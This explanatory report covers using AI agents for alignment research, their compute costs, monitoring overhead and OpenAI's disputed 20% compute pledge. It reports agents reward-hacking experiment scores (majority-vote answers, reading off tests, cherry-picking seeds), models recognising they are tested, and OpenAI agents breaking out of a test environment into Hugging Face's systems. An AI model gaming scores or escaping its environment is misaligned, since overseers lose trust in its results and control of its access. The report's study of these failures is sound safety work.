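# Using AI systems for safety research: compute costs, access, and control of the research

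## What automated safety research is and what it needs

Automated safety research is the use of AI systems to do work that human safety researchers would otherwise do. Its main subject is alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals and stay within the limits their developers intend. An alignment researcher might ask why a chatbot gives in to a user who is plainly wrong, or whether a model that behaves well in tests also behaves well outside them, and then look for a training method that makes the problem rarer. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems better at tasks, whatever their goals, such as solving harder mathematics, writing longer programs or working for more hours without help.

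### Alignment research and capabilities research

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, distinguishes an AI system's capabilities from its alignment. Capabilities are the tasks the system can perform and how competently it performs them, while alignment is its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair code that fails its tests. The model may lack the capability to find the fault, or it may delete the tests and report success, which is an alignment problem. Researchers call this kind of alignment problem reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task.

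The meaning of "alignment" is not settled. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a broader sense, in which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. In that sense the weak model is misaligned too, and alignment research overlaps with work on making models more reliable.

Some work advances both safety and capabilities, wherever the line between them is drawn. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. After its initial training, a language model only continues the text it is given, so it may respond to a question with another question. In RLHF, people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers train the first model to write answers that the second one rates highly. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) lists RLHF as a current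 technique for aligning AI. Rob Wiblin, introducing lectures by RLHF's co-inventor Paul Christiano in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), calls it "a key technique that made ChatGPT possible", so the same training also helped turn the model into a product people would pay for.

Capabilities research and alignment research differ most in how researchers find out whether they have succeeded. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes capabilities research as a tight loop in which researchers train a model, measure it against a benchmark, adjust the training, and repeat. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare systems. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will do something harmful once it is in use,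 and they cannot safely find out by letting it try. They instead measure stand-ins, such as the model's honesty in staged conversations, signals from inside the network, or the effect of a method on a weaker model, and then judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks with clear criteria for success "crisp" and tasks without them "fuzzy", and they find far more fuzzy tasks in alignment.

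Another problem with the stand-ins is that a model can pass a test of conduct by recognising that it is being tested and behaving accordingly. A fresh mathematics test doesn't have this problem, because a model can't pass it by pretending to be good at mathematics unless the scoring is flawed. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites Anthropic's examination of its Mythos Preview model, where probes of the network's internal activity picked up signs of such recognition in 29 percent of transcripts. The model's written output mentioned it in about 1 percent.

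In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about much of the field. He counts experimental alignment work as normal science, which is harder to judge than progress on a numerical metric but which people have a decent record of judging. He worries more about conceptual work, where researchers must rely on reasoning without experiments or proofs.

### The Superalignment plan

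In 2022, the machine-learning researcher Jan Leike sketched the idea of an automated alignment researcher. OpenAI made it a company programme on 5 July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist. The company pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. (Compute is processing power, measured in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or money.) The team aimed within four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

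RLHF works only as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and OpenAI expected that they could not do this reliably for systems far more capable than themselves. Its team therefore aimed first to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this system on vast amounts of compute and use it to align its successors step by step. To check whether it could trust the first one, the team planned to have AI systems help people evaluate hard tasks, to automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal workings, and to train some models to be misaligned on purpose to test whether its methods caught them.

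Leike explained the plan that month to Filan (2023), in *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*. He pictured AI taking over one type of task after another, rather than replacing one employee after another. He divided the tasks into ordinary machine-learning work, such as writing and running experiments and looking at the results, and work specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve human oversight. Leike expected the AI industry to automate the ordinary work anyway, which left his team the alignment questions. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar argument in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He thinks the skills for automating alignment experiments overlap so heavily with those for capabilities research that speeding up their development is not a priority. He would put the effort into conceptual work, which he takes to include designing benchmarks.

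Filan objected that an AI creative enough to solve alignment, able to plan, and well informed about how models go wrong already sounds dangerous, so someone would have to align it before it could help. Leike replied that the order in which models acquire skills is an empirical question. Developers can measure how good a model is at deception or at copying itself out of the company, he said, and compare that with its usefulness. He added that the work could be split into small, well-defined tasks that don't require long-term goals. Filan was not fully satisfied, because even "look at the results and suggest what to do next" seems to require keeping the larger goal in mind.

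Automated alignment researchers now exist for narrow tasks. In two experiments that Anthropic published in 2026, agents found training methods that outscored those of human researchers, though in one experiment the humans had no chance to revise their ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) cautions that the result does not mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, because the team chose a problem with a single objective score.

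### One research cycle

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes the later of the two experiments in enough detail to follow from start to finish. The researchers in the experiment were AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on one fault in a small open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. One of the ten faults was sycophancy, which the team defined as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

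A person sets the goal. The agent receives a briefing with the behaviour to fix, three to five benchmarks, the model's current score on each, and the rules. Preparing the briefing takes a lot of human work. For each candidate benchmark, the team read about 25 test items and 25 model responses before deciding whether to include it.

Then the agent reads a literature survey, in which four other agents have already written up each known method as a short recipe. It looks at a leaderboard of what its peers have tried, searches the web and ranks a few candidate ideas. It writes up its choice as a miniature paper, which the system freezes before any results come in so that the agent cannot invent a justification afterwards. For sycophancy, nearly every proposal was a variant of training the model on those of its own answers that did not give way to the user.

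A monitoring model then reads the code and refuses approval if the method uses benchmark data, copies the behaviour of a stronger model or differs from what the paper describes. If the code is approved, the agent fine-tunes the target model, which means training it further on additional data to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. Fine-tuning here takes about 30 minutes on one high-end chip.

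A separate program then scores the result. For each benchmark it computes how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect one the training has closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If the model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 on a scale that ends at 1, the fraction is 0.3 / 0.6, or one half. The program combines the benchmarks by their geometric mean, which multiplies the fractions together before taking the root. Fractions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent scores zero for a method that leaves one benchmark unchanged. The program also disqualifies any method that clearly damages the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

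The agent posts its score to a forum shared by the five agents working on the same fault, records what it tried in a memory file, and repeats the process for up to 48 hours or until scores level off. Afterwards the team tests leading methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw and in open-ended conversations where another model tries to provoke the fault. People can read the frozen papers to see what each method does and why. Chen and colleagues suggest that, in such work, people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods in numbers no human team could match, and people refine what the agents find.

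### What the cycle consumes

Several steps in this cycle need compute. Training the target model takes chips, and so does running the agent, which is itself a large model that produces text for hours. Developers measure that text in tokens, the short words or pieces of longer words that language models read and write, and they usually charge by the token. The monitor and the models that grade answers use tokens too.

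The agent also has to be capable enough to do the research, so whoever runs the cycle needs permission to use a strong model. Chen and colleagues worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme and used one of the company's own models. Other researchers depend on which models a company sells, who it sells them to, and which filters it applies. Filters matter because safety research can look like misuse. The jailbreak benchmarks consist of disguised harmful requests, and a safeguard classifier, a program that blocks or reroutes requests it classifies as dangerous, may not distinguish a researcher from an attacker.

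Small open-weight models are convenient to experiment on, but people worry about frontier models, the most capable in existence. To find out whether a method works on one, a researcher needs access to the developer's internal systems. Chen and colleagues had this access for one trial, in which an agent trained an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a copy saved partway through training that the public never receives. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) gives an idea of what such access can include: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and talks with the responsible engineers.

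Automated safety research needs someone to set its direction. The agents in the sycophancy runs chose their own methods, but people had chosen sycophancy as the fault to fix and picked the scores to measure it. A fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark, so an agent of this design has no score to improve. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that even when agents build the benchmarks, people still play a pivotal part, especially in coming up with the ideas.

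Someone also has to be able to check the output, which gets harder as the volume grows. Lermen offers a rough calculation. Ten thousand agents that each write 1,000 tokens a second produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words a minute, 40 hours a week, get through roughly 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the agents' output. The inputs are round guesses, and a sensible reviewer would not try to read every token. But changing any one guess severalfold would still leave a huge gap, so reviewers will have to rely on samples, summaries or other AI systems.

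### Why the inputs matter

Proponents of automated safety research hope that alignment research could grow as fast as compute allows. Human experts are few and take years to train, whereas with AI, Leike told Filan, "all you need to do is buy more GPUs", the chips on which models run. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the earlier of Anthropic's two experiments, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe their agents as turning compute into alignment progress. They ran nine agents at a time, but suggest that thousands could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours.

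How far the hope can go depends on what people keep for themselves. If they still do a share *h* of the original work at their old pace, and agents do the rest *s* times faster, the whole runs

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*)

times as fast as before. With people doing 1 percent and agents working a hundred times faster, research speeds up about fiftyfold, and even infinitely fast agents could not push it past a hundredfold. Leike accordingly wanted 99 or 99.9 percent of tasks automated. The pressure of that arithmetic is visible already: Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote Anthropic's statement that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input. Setting directions and checking results are among the things people would be waited on for, so a company in a hurry has a reason to do less of both.

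People also disagree about whether alignment would gain more than capabilities. Leike argued to Filan that it would, because the alignment community is much smaller and would benefit more from an equal boost. Lermen denies that the boost would be equal, because agents improve fastest on work that can be scored cleanly, which favours capabilities. Leike's argument also weakens once agents do most of the work, because the number of people in a field then matters less than the compute its agents receive, and the companies decide how to divide that compute.

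Carlsmith writes that even if the agents were good enough, automated alignment research could fail for lack of compute, staff or time, among other things. A few companies hold much of what the work needs. By Anthropic's own count, cited by Pistillo and colleagues, about 30,000 agents were working on its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, for all purposes and not only safety. Pistillo and colleagues expect the most capable systems to run first in internal deployment, where a company uses a model for its own work. They note that companies disclose what happens there voluntarily, sporadically and by their own measures. A university group that can pay for the chips and tokens can download a small model and repeat the sycophancy runs, but it would need Anthropic to grant it access to repeat the trial on the Opus checkpoint.

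## What a run of automated alignment research costs

A university group could repeat the published experiments for thousands of dollars. The cost can be worked out for two of them, and the larger figure is about $18,000, for an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. These sums are low mainly because the agents worked on small models. The chips needed to run the same experiment on a frontier-size model could cost a hundred times as much.

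### The April 2026 experiment

The experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, a way to study today how people might supervise smarter-than-human AI. A small model, the teacher, stands in for the human supervisor, and a larger model, the student, stands in for the smarter system. Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher labeled many pairs, often wrongly, and the student trained on those labels. The agents had to find a method that would make the student better than its teacher.

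The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the same student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of pairs right, and the student gets 80 percent right after training on correct labels and 75 percent after training on the teacher's labels. The student has then recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

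Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 in tokens and model training, or $22 per agent-hour. Neither its summary nor the full paper gives separate figures for tokens and training.

The agents were not obviously cheaper than the people. If both researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic's August study paid its human participants, their wages came to $16,800. The agents got a far better result for similar money, but they also had about seven times as many working hours and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that these unlimited submissions turned their test set into a validation set, which is data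 used to choose between attempts. The 0.97 may therefore partly reflect the selection of lucky results.

Transfer to new tasks is better evidence. The team tested two leading methods on mathematics and coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a solution was correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still double the human baseline. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

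The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full paper identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the trial doesn't show how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that their own set-up limited the gain, because they had asked the model only for a one-letter choice between two answers, and the preferences this produced were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes.

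The agents' starting prompts made a large difference to the results the team got for its money. Each agent received a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that inspect a network's internals or reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and finished below 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. The nine prompts were short, so they must have been the cheapest improvement in the experiment.

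More detailed instructions had the opposite effect in the team's development runs. Agents with a fixed workflow rushed through planning into full training runs, while agents without one tested an idea with little compute before committing to it. The team also tried having Claude write many specific ideas in advance. Many of these sounded principled but did not work, and the agents kept wasting compute on them after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have used it elsewhere.

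Some of the agents' high scores came from reward hacking. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student pick that answer without using the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs against tests and read off which ones worked. Others repeated a training run with many random starting values and kept the run that happened to score highest. The team detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the team had predicted them, and agents found new hacks after each fix. Limiting submissions stopped the hacks only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours. The $18,000 covers only compute and API calls (requests to a model through its developer's paid interface), not the pay of the people who tracked down the hacks.

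### The August 2026 experiment

The sycophancy runs described earlier were part of a study of ten faults. The other nine were compliance with jailbreaks, obedience to instructions inserted into data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking, and concealing uncertainty. The target models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

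For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models at least 1.8 times as large as the targets. The largest difference Chen and colleagues tested was 4.7 times, and the difference for deception, their opening example, was 4.5 times.

The study compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the faults. The researchers contributed 30 ideas on seven faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so chance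 inflates it. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

The team also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although varied starting points had helped in April. One possible reason is that all the August agents first read a survey of known methods, which may have given them most of what a human suggestion would add. When the team removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 percent, though this compares only one run with another.

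The study gives no total cost. It puts an agent's use of Claude at roughly $4 an hour, against the $150 an hour it paid people. Five agents working the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960. Training 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours on one of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost $225 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The total is about $1,200, not including scoring. A researcher who spent eight hours on one idea also cost $1,200. The agents' hourly rate is almost forty times lower, but a run takes 240 agent-hours.

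Preparing the benchmarks probably costs as much again. The team read about 50 items and responses per candidate benchmark, which at an assumed two minutes each takes 100 minutes. Each fault needed four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one, so the reading would have taken 7 to 10 hours and cost $1,000 to $1,500 at the same wage. The cost would be higher if the team rejected many candidates. A group cannot save money by using a single benchmark, because agents that optimised only one found methods that did not generalise.

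Scoring that uses little compute is also less precise. Chen and colleagues limited their check on general abilities to 700 questions so that it would run in minutes on one chip after every attempt. A check that small detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. The reported methods lowered the models' ability to follow instructions for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of those faults, yet every method passed. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting drops half as large would take about four times as many questions.

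*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) makes a more modest claim than the blog post, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The published title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to faults that researchers already know how to measure, and the abstract now describes the human ideas as "one-shot". Both versions list the same limitations. The team did not test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and it measured side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. The 28 participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, since those at leading companies may have more time and resources.

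Anthropic's fellowship programme had produced a simpler system in March. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) describe an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, writes similar prompts to find out how far the fault extends, and then searches for a training mix that removes it. On a public sycophancy benchmark, the agent cut a 7-billion-parameter model's failure rate from 68 to 42 percent. They report no costs, but when they applied the same training settings to an 8-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on a knowledge benchmark fell from 46 to 12 percent. If settings transfer this badly, a group has to pay for part of the search again with each new model.

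### Adding up the bill

The cost of a run has four parts:

total cost = agent tokens + experiments + monitoring + human review

Agent tokens are the text the agents read and write while they plan, code and interpret results. Experiments are the training runs on the model under study and the tests of each trained version. Monitoring is the compute other programs use to watch the agents. Human review is the time people spend preparing the task and checking the output.

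The April total of $18,000 covers the first two parts, tokens and experiments, but the split between them has to be assumed. If tokens cost $4 per agent-hour, as in August, the April agents' 800 hours cost $3,200, or 18 percent of the total, and experiments made up the rest. In the estimate for an August run, tokens make up about 80 percent. The calculation below therefore uses two splits, with experiments at 20 percent and at 80 percent of the total.

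Frontier companies have published only one figure for the compute that monitoring uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Small detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", where inference means running a model rather than training it. OpenAI says the figure varies substantially with the kind of work.

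The 20 percent is a share of the compute used for the work that the system monitors, not of OpenAI's total compute. In August, the system covered reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of the newer Astra model with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say what share of its total compute this work used, so outsiders cannot convert the percentage into dollars. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

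Monitoring coverage has since grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published at the end of October, describes four automated layers backed by human responders. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system now also monitors all internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An OpenAI researcher who used Codex for alignment experiments would therefore add to the cost of monitoring.

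In an automated research run, the text the agents write is inference, so monitoring at OpenAI's rate adds at least 20 percent to the token cost. It could add more in reinforcement learning, because the many answers that the model under study writes during training are also inference. If the system monitored everything in the April run, the overhead would be at most 20 percent of $18,000, or $3,600. The calculation uses the lower figure, 20 percent of agent tokens, and assumes that the April total included no comparable monitoring.

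OpenAI's safeguards also delayed its research, and the formula doesn't include such delays. OpenAI paused many research workloads until it could move them to more secure systems, though it says it moved safety and alignment work first.

Human review is the least certain cost. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have, but they don't say how many hours. The calculation uses 40 hours at $150 an hour, or $6,000. It is unclear whether 40 hours would be enough to establish that a good score reflects a sound result.

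### A model 100 times larger

The student in April had 4 billion parameters. A model 100 times larger has 400 billion. A standard approximation gives the arithmetic needed to train a model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more. With the same amount of training data, a model with 100 times the parameters needs 100 times the compute.

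Training the small model on 10 million tokens, an illustrative figure, takes 6 × 4 billion × 10 million operations, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in ten minutes. The large model needs 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would take the same chip almost 17 hours. In practice, many chips would share the work, but their combined running time would be at least as long. The compute needed to test the trained model rises in the same proportion, because inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

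The table applies this to the April run. It assumes that the agents run the same number of experiments on the same amount of data, that the price per operation stays the same, and that the agents write no more text than before.

| Part of the bill | 4 billion parameters, experiments 20% of April total | 4 billion parameters, experiments 80% | 400 billion parameters, from the 20% split | 400 billion parameters, from the 80% split |
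|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tokens | $14,400 | $3,600 | $14,400 | $3,600 |
| Experiments | $3,600 | $14,400 | $360,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Monitoring | $2,880 | $720 | $2,880 | $720 |
| Human review | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $26,880 | $24,720 | $383,280 | $1,450,320 |

The unknown split hardly affects the total for the small model but changes it almost fourfold for the large one. Experiments make up more than 90 percent of the large model's total under either split. Monitoring all the compute in the large run would add about $75,000 under one split and $289,000 under the other.

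The factor of 100 is an upper estimate for the many large models that use only part of their network for each token, because the formula should then count only the parameters in use. But the calculation leaves out the extra engineering that a large model requires. Wen and colleagues mention that a method for production also has to suit the available hardware and existing infrastructure, which a single score does not measure.

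A group with a fixed budget would have to try fewer ideas if the model were larger. In August, the agents scored roughly 150 methods for each fault. With the same chips and a model 100 times larger, they could score only one or two. That would remove most of the agents' advantage, since their best results came from trying many methods and keeping what worked.

Researchers can avoid much of this cost by searching on small models and testing only the best methods on large ones. A run on the 400-billion-parameter model still costs as much as 100 small runs, but a group might need only a few. The evidence that this works is limited. The August methods transferred to models up to 4.7 times larger, far short of 100 times, and the April method showed no clear gain on Sonnet 4. Searching on small models may also miss good ideas. In April, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in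 the prompt mostly failed because the small models were not capable enough, and Wen and colleagues think these methods might work on stronger models.

Training on less data also saves money. In the August trial on the early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5. To keep each attempt cheap and fast, the team allowed it only to write training data, not to invent training methods. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. If each example had 1,000 tokens, training a 400-billion-parameter model on the set once would take about four chip-hours, which even a small group could afford. The audit, which consists of many conversations with another model, adds to the cost, but Chen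 and colleagues do not say how much.

Harder faults would raise the cost again. Chen and colleagues point out that each agent could try many ideas because training took only half an hour on one chip. Some faults may appear only when a model works on a task for days, and observing them reliably may take many long runs. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities. One remedy they propose is a model that predicts whether an idea will work, so that agents run long experiments only on the most promising ideas.

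### Whether falling prices solve the problem

Token prices fall quickly, but a research group pays for finished work, and the two prices can move differently:

cost of a completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

If the price of a token halves but agents write twice as many tokens per attempt, the task costs the same. The evidence on cost per task, from Gundlach and colleagues (2025) and Zhu (2026), is mixed.

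Researchers also use more inference as agents become more useful. OpenAI reports that its median researcher, ranked by agent usage, made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and one at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. By comparison, the whole April experiment, with nine agents and all their training runs, averaged $3,600 a day. API prices are what customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be lower.

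A 90 percent fall in token prices, with agents using no more tokens than before, would cut the total cost for the small model in the table by 58 percent if tokens made up most of the April bill, and by 16 percent if experiments did. For the large model, the total would fall by 4 percent and 0.3 percent in the same two cases, because almost all the money is spent on experiments.

Cheaper chips would help more because they would also lower the cost of experiments. If tokens, experiments and monitoring all became ten times cheaper, the large run would cost between about $44,000 and $150,000, which is still 1.6 to 6 times what the small run costs at today's prices. The small run would cost about $8,000, of which $6,000 would pay for people's time.

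## How AI companies divide compute between safety and other work

A safety team inside an AI company asks the company for chips rather than renting them as a university group would. It competes for them with the teams that train the next model and serve customers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to set aside some of its compute for safety research, but people still disagree about what it promised.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

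OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways on the same page. In the opening lines, it announced the Superalignment team and said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it was dedicating that compute "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The first version reads as a promise to the new team, while the second commits the compute to a problem that OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute to solving. Both versions cover only compute "secured to date", which excludes anything OpenAI acquired later.

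Retellings soon left out this limit. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The South China Morning Post ran a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's compute power.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after promising it 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by July 2023. Sutskever and Leike left in the same week, and OpenAI reassigned the rest of the team of about 25. Kahn (2024) investigated the promise for Fortune in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, drawing on half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and its leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between budget meetings.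 One source said the shortage had kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. His sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. They agreed on the main claim but disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One said it had existed from the start.

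Leike backed part of this account under his own name. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute," he wrote on resigning, and he said the research was getting harder and harder to do. He did not mention the 20 percent. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that he complained more broadly of a long disagreement with the leadership about the company's core priorities. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him publicly and described a different approach to safety, in which they wanted to put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make future models safe.

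That summer, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about the pledge. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, they asked what the company was doing to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't, what percentage it did dedicate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company was upholding the commitment, but he gave no current percentage. He described the commitment as 20 percent of the computing resources "we had secured", spread over several years, and said OpenAI had always intended it for "safety efforts happening across our company, not just to a specific team".

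BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported the promise as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, again without the 2023 limit. Altman also left out the limit in a post quoted by NDTV, where he wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

OpenAI's announcement partly supports Kwon, since it said that many teams would contribute. But in 2023 the compute was meant for superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. Kwon's wording, "safety efforts" across the company, could include that existing work, so under his version OpenAI could meet the pledge with compute it would have used anyway.

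According to a summary by Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. Older chips do less computation per hour, so if OpenAI had counted chips or chip-hours without adjusting for speed, the team's share would have looked larger than it was.

### What 20 percent could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the amount. It could have been 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year, adding up to 20. It could also have been 1 or 2 percent a year at first, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year.

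On all of these readings the amount depends on the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, while its total kept growing. If the total multiplies by *g* each year, then after *t* years

share of current compute = pledged share of 2023 compute / *g*ᵗ

If OpenAI's capacity tripled each year, 20 percent of the 2023 level would be about 6.7 percent of the total after one year (20 / 3) and 0.7 percent after three (20 / 27). The table also shows slower and faster growth.

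| Total compute each year | 20% a year, after one year | 20% a year, after three years | 5% a year, after one year | 5% a year, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| Triples | 6.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Quadruples | 5% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

Delay would further reduce the share of OpenAI's capacity needed to meet the pledge. Suppose OpenAI had provided 1 percent of its 2023 capacity in each of the first three years and left 17 percent for the fourth. If capacity tripled every year, the final instalment would take about 0.6 percent of OpenAI's capacity at the start of the fourth year. If the pledge meant 20 percent of one year's computing at the 2023 level, then at the same growth rate OpenAI could have delivered all of it in July 2026 by giving the safety researchers all its chips for less than three days.

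Tripling each year is an assumption, and outside estimates can test it only loosely. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had 1.5 million of those, it would have had roughly 96,000 in July 2023 if its capacity tripled each year, or 265,000 if it doubled. OpenAI gave no figure in its announcement. It also didn't define "secured", which could mean only chips already running or could include chips on order.

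How the New Yorker's figure compares with the pledge also depends on the base. If the team got 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's 2023 compute, it got well under even 5 percent a year. But if the figure is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, it may be close to the 5 percent reading, because with total compute tripling, a yearly 5 percent of the 2023 level would have shrunk to just under 2 percent of the total by May 2024. Kahn's sources measured against July 2023, and by their account OpenAI missed the "20 percent each year" reading in the first year. The back-loaded reading is harder to refute because the four years end in July 2027, more than three years after OpenAI dissolved the team.

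### What companies disclose now

The public knows more about how many chips exist than about how companies use them. Epoch estimates that the three companies account for less than a quarter of the world total of 16 million H100-equivalents. For the world total, Epoch assumes that chips come into use about three months after they are sold. Google DeepMind's use is harder to estimate because it shares chips with the rest of Google, but Epoch guesses that it uses slightly under half of Google's total. None of these figures separates research from serving customers, or safety research from other research.

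Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports how the company allocates compute, how much of its research AI performs, and how well people oversee its agents. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Safety's share of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself was 12 percent. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it counted compute as capabilities compute when it advanced safety and capabilities equally.

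One week is a small sample. A large training run can occupy much of a company's capacity for weeks and then end, so the safety share could change considerably without any change in policy. Anthropic also decided for itself what counted as safety work. Still, the figure has a stated base and period, which makes it more informative than anything OpenAI has said about its pledge.

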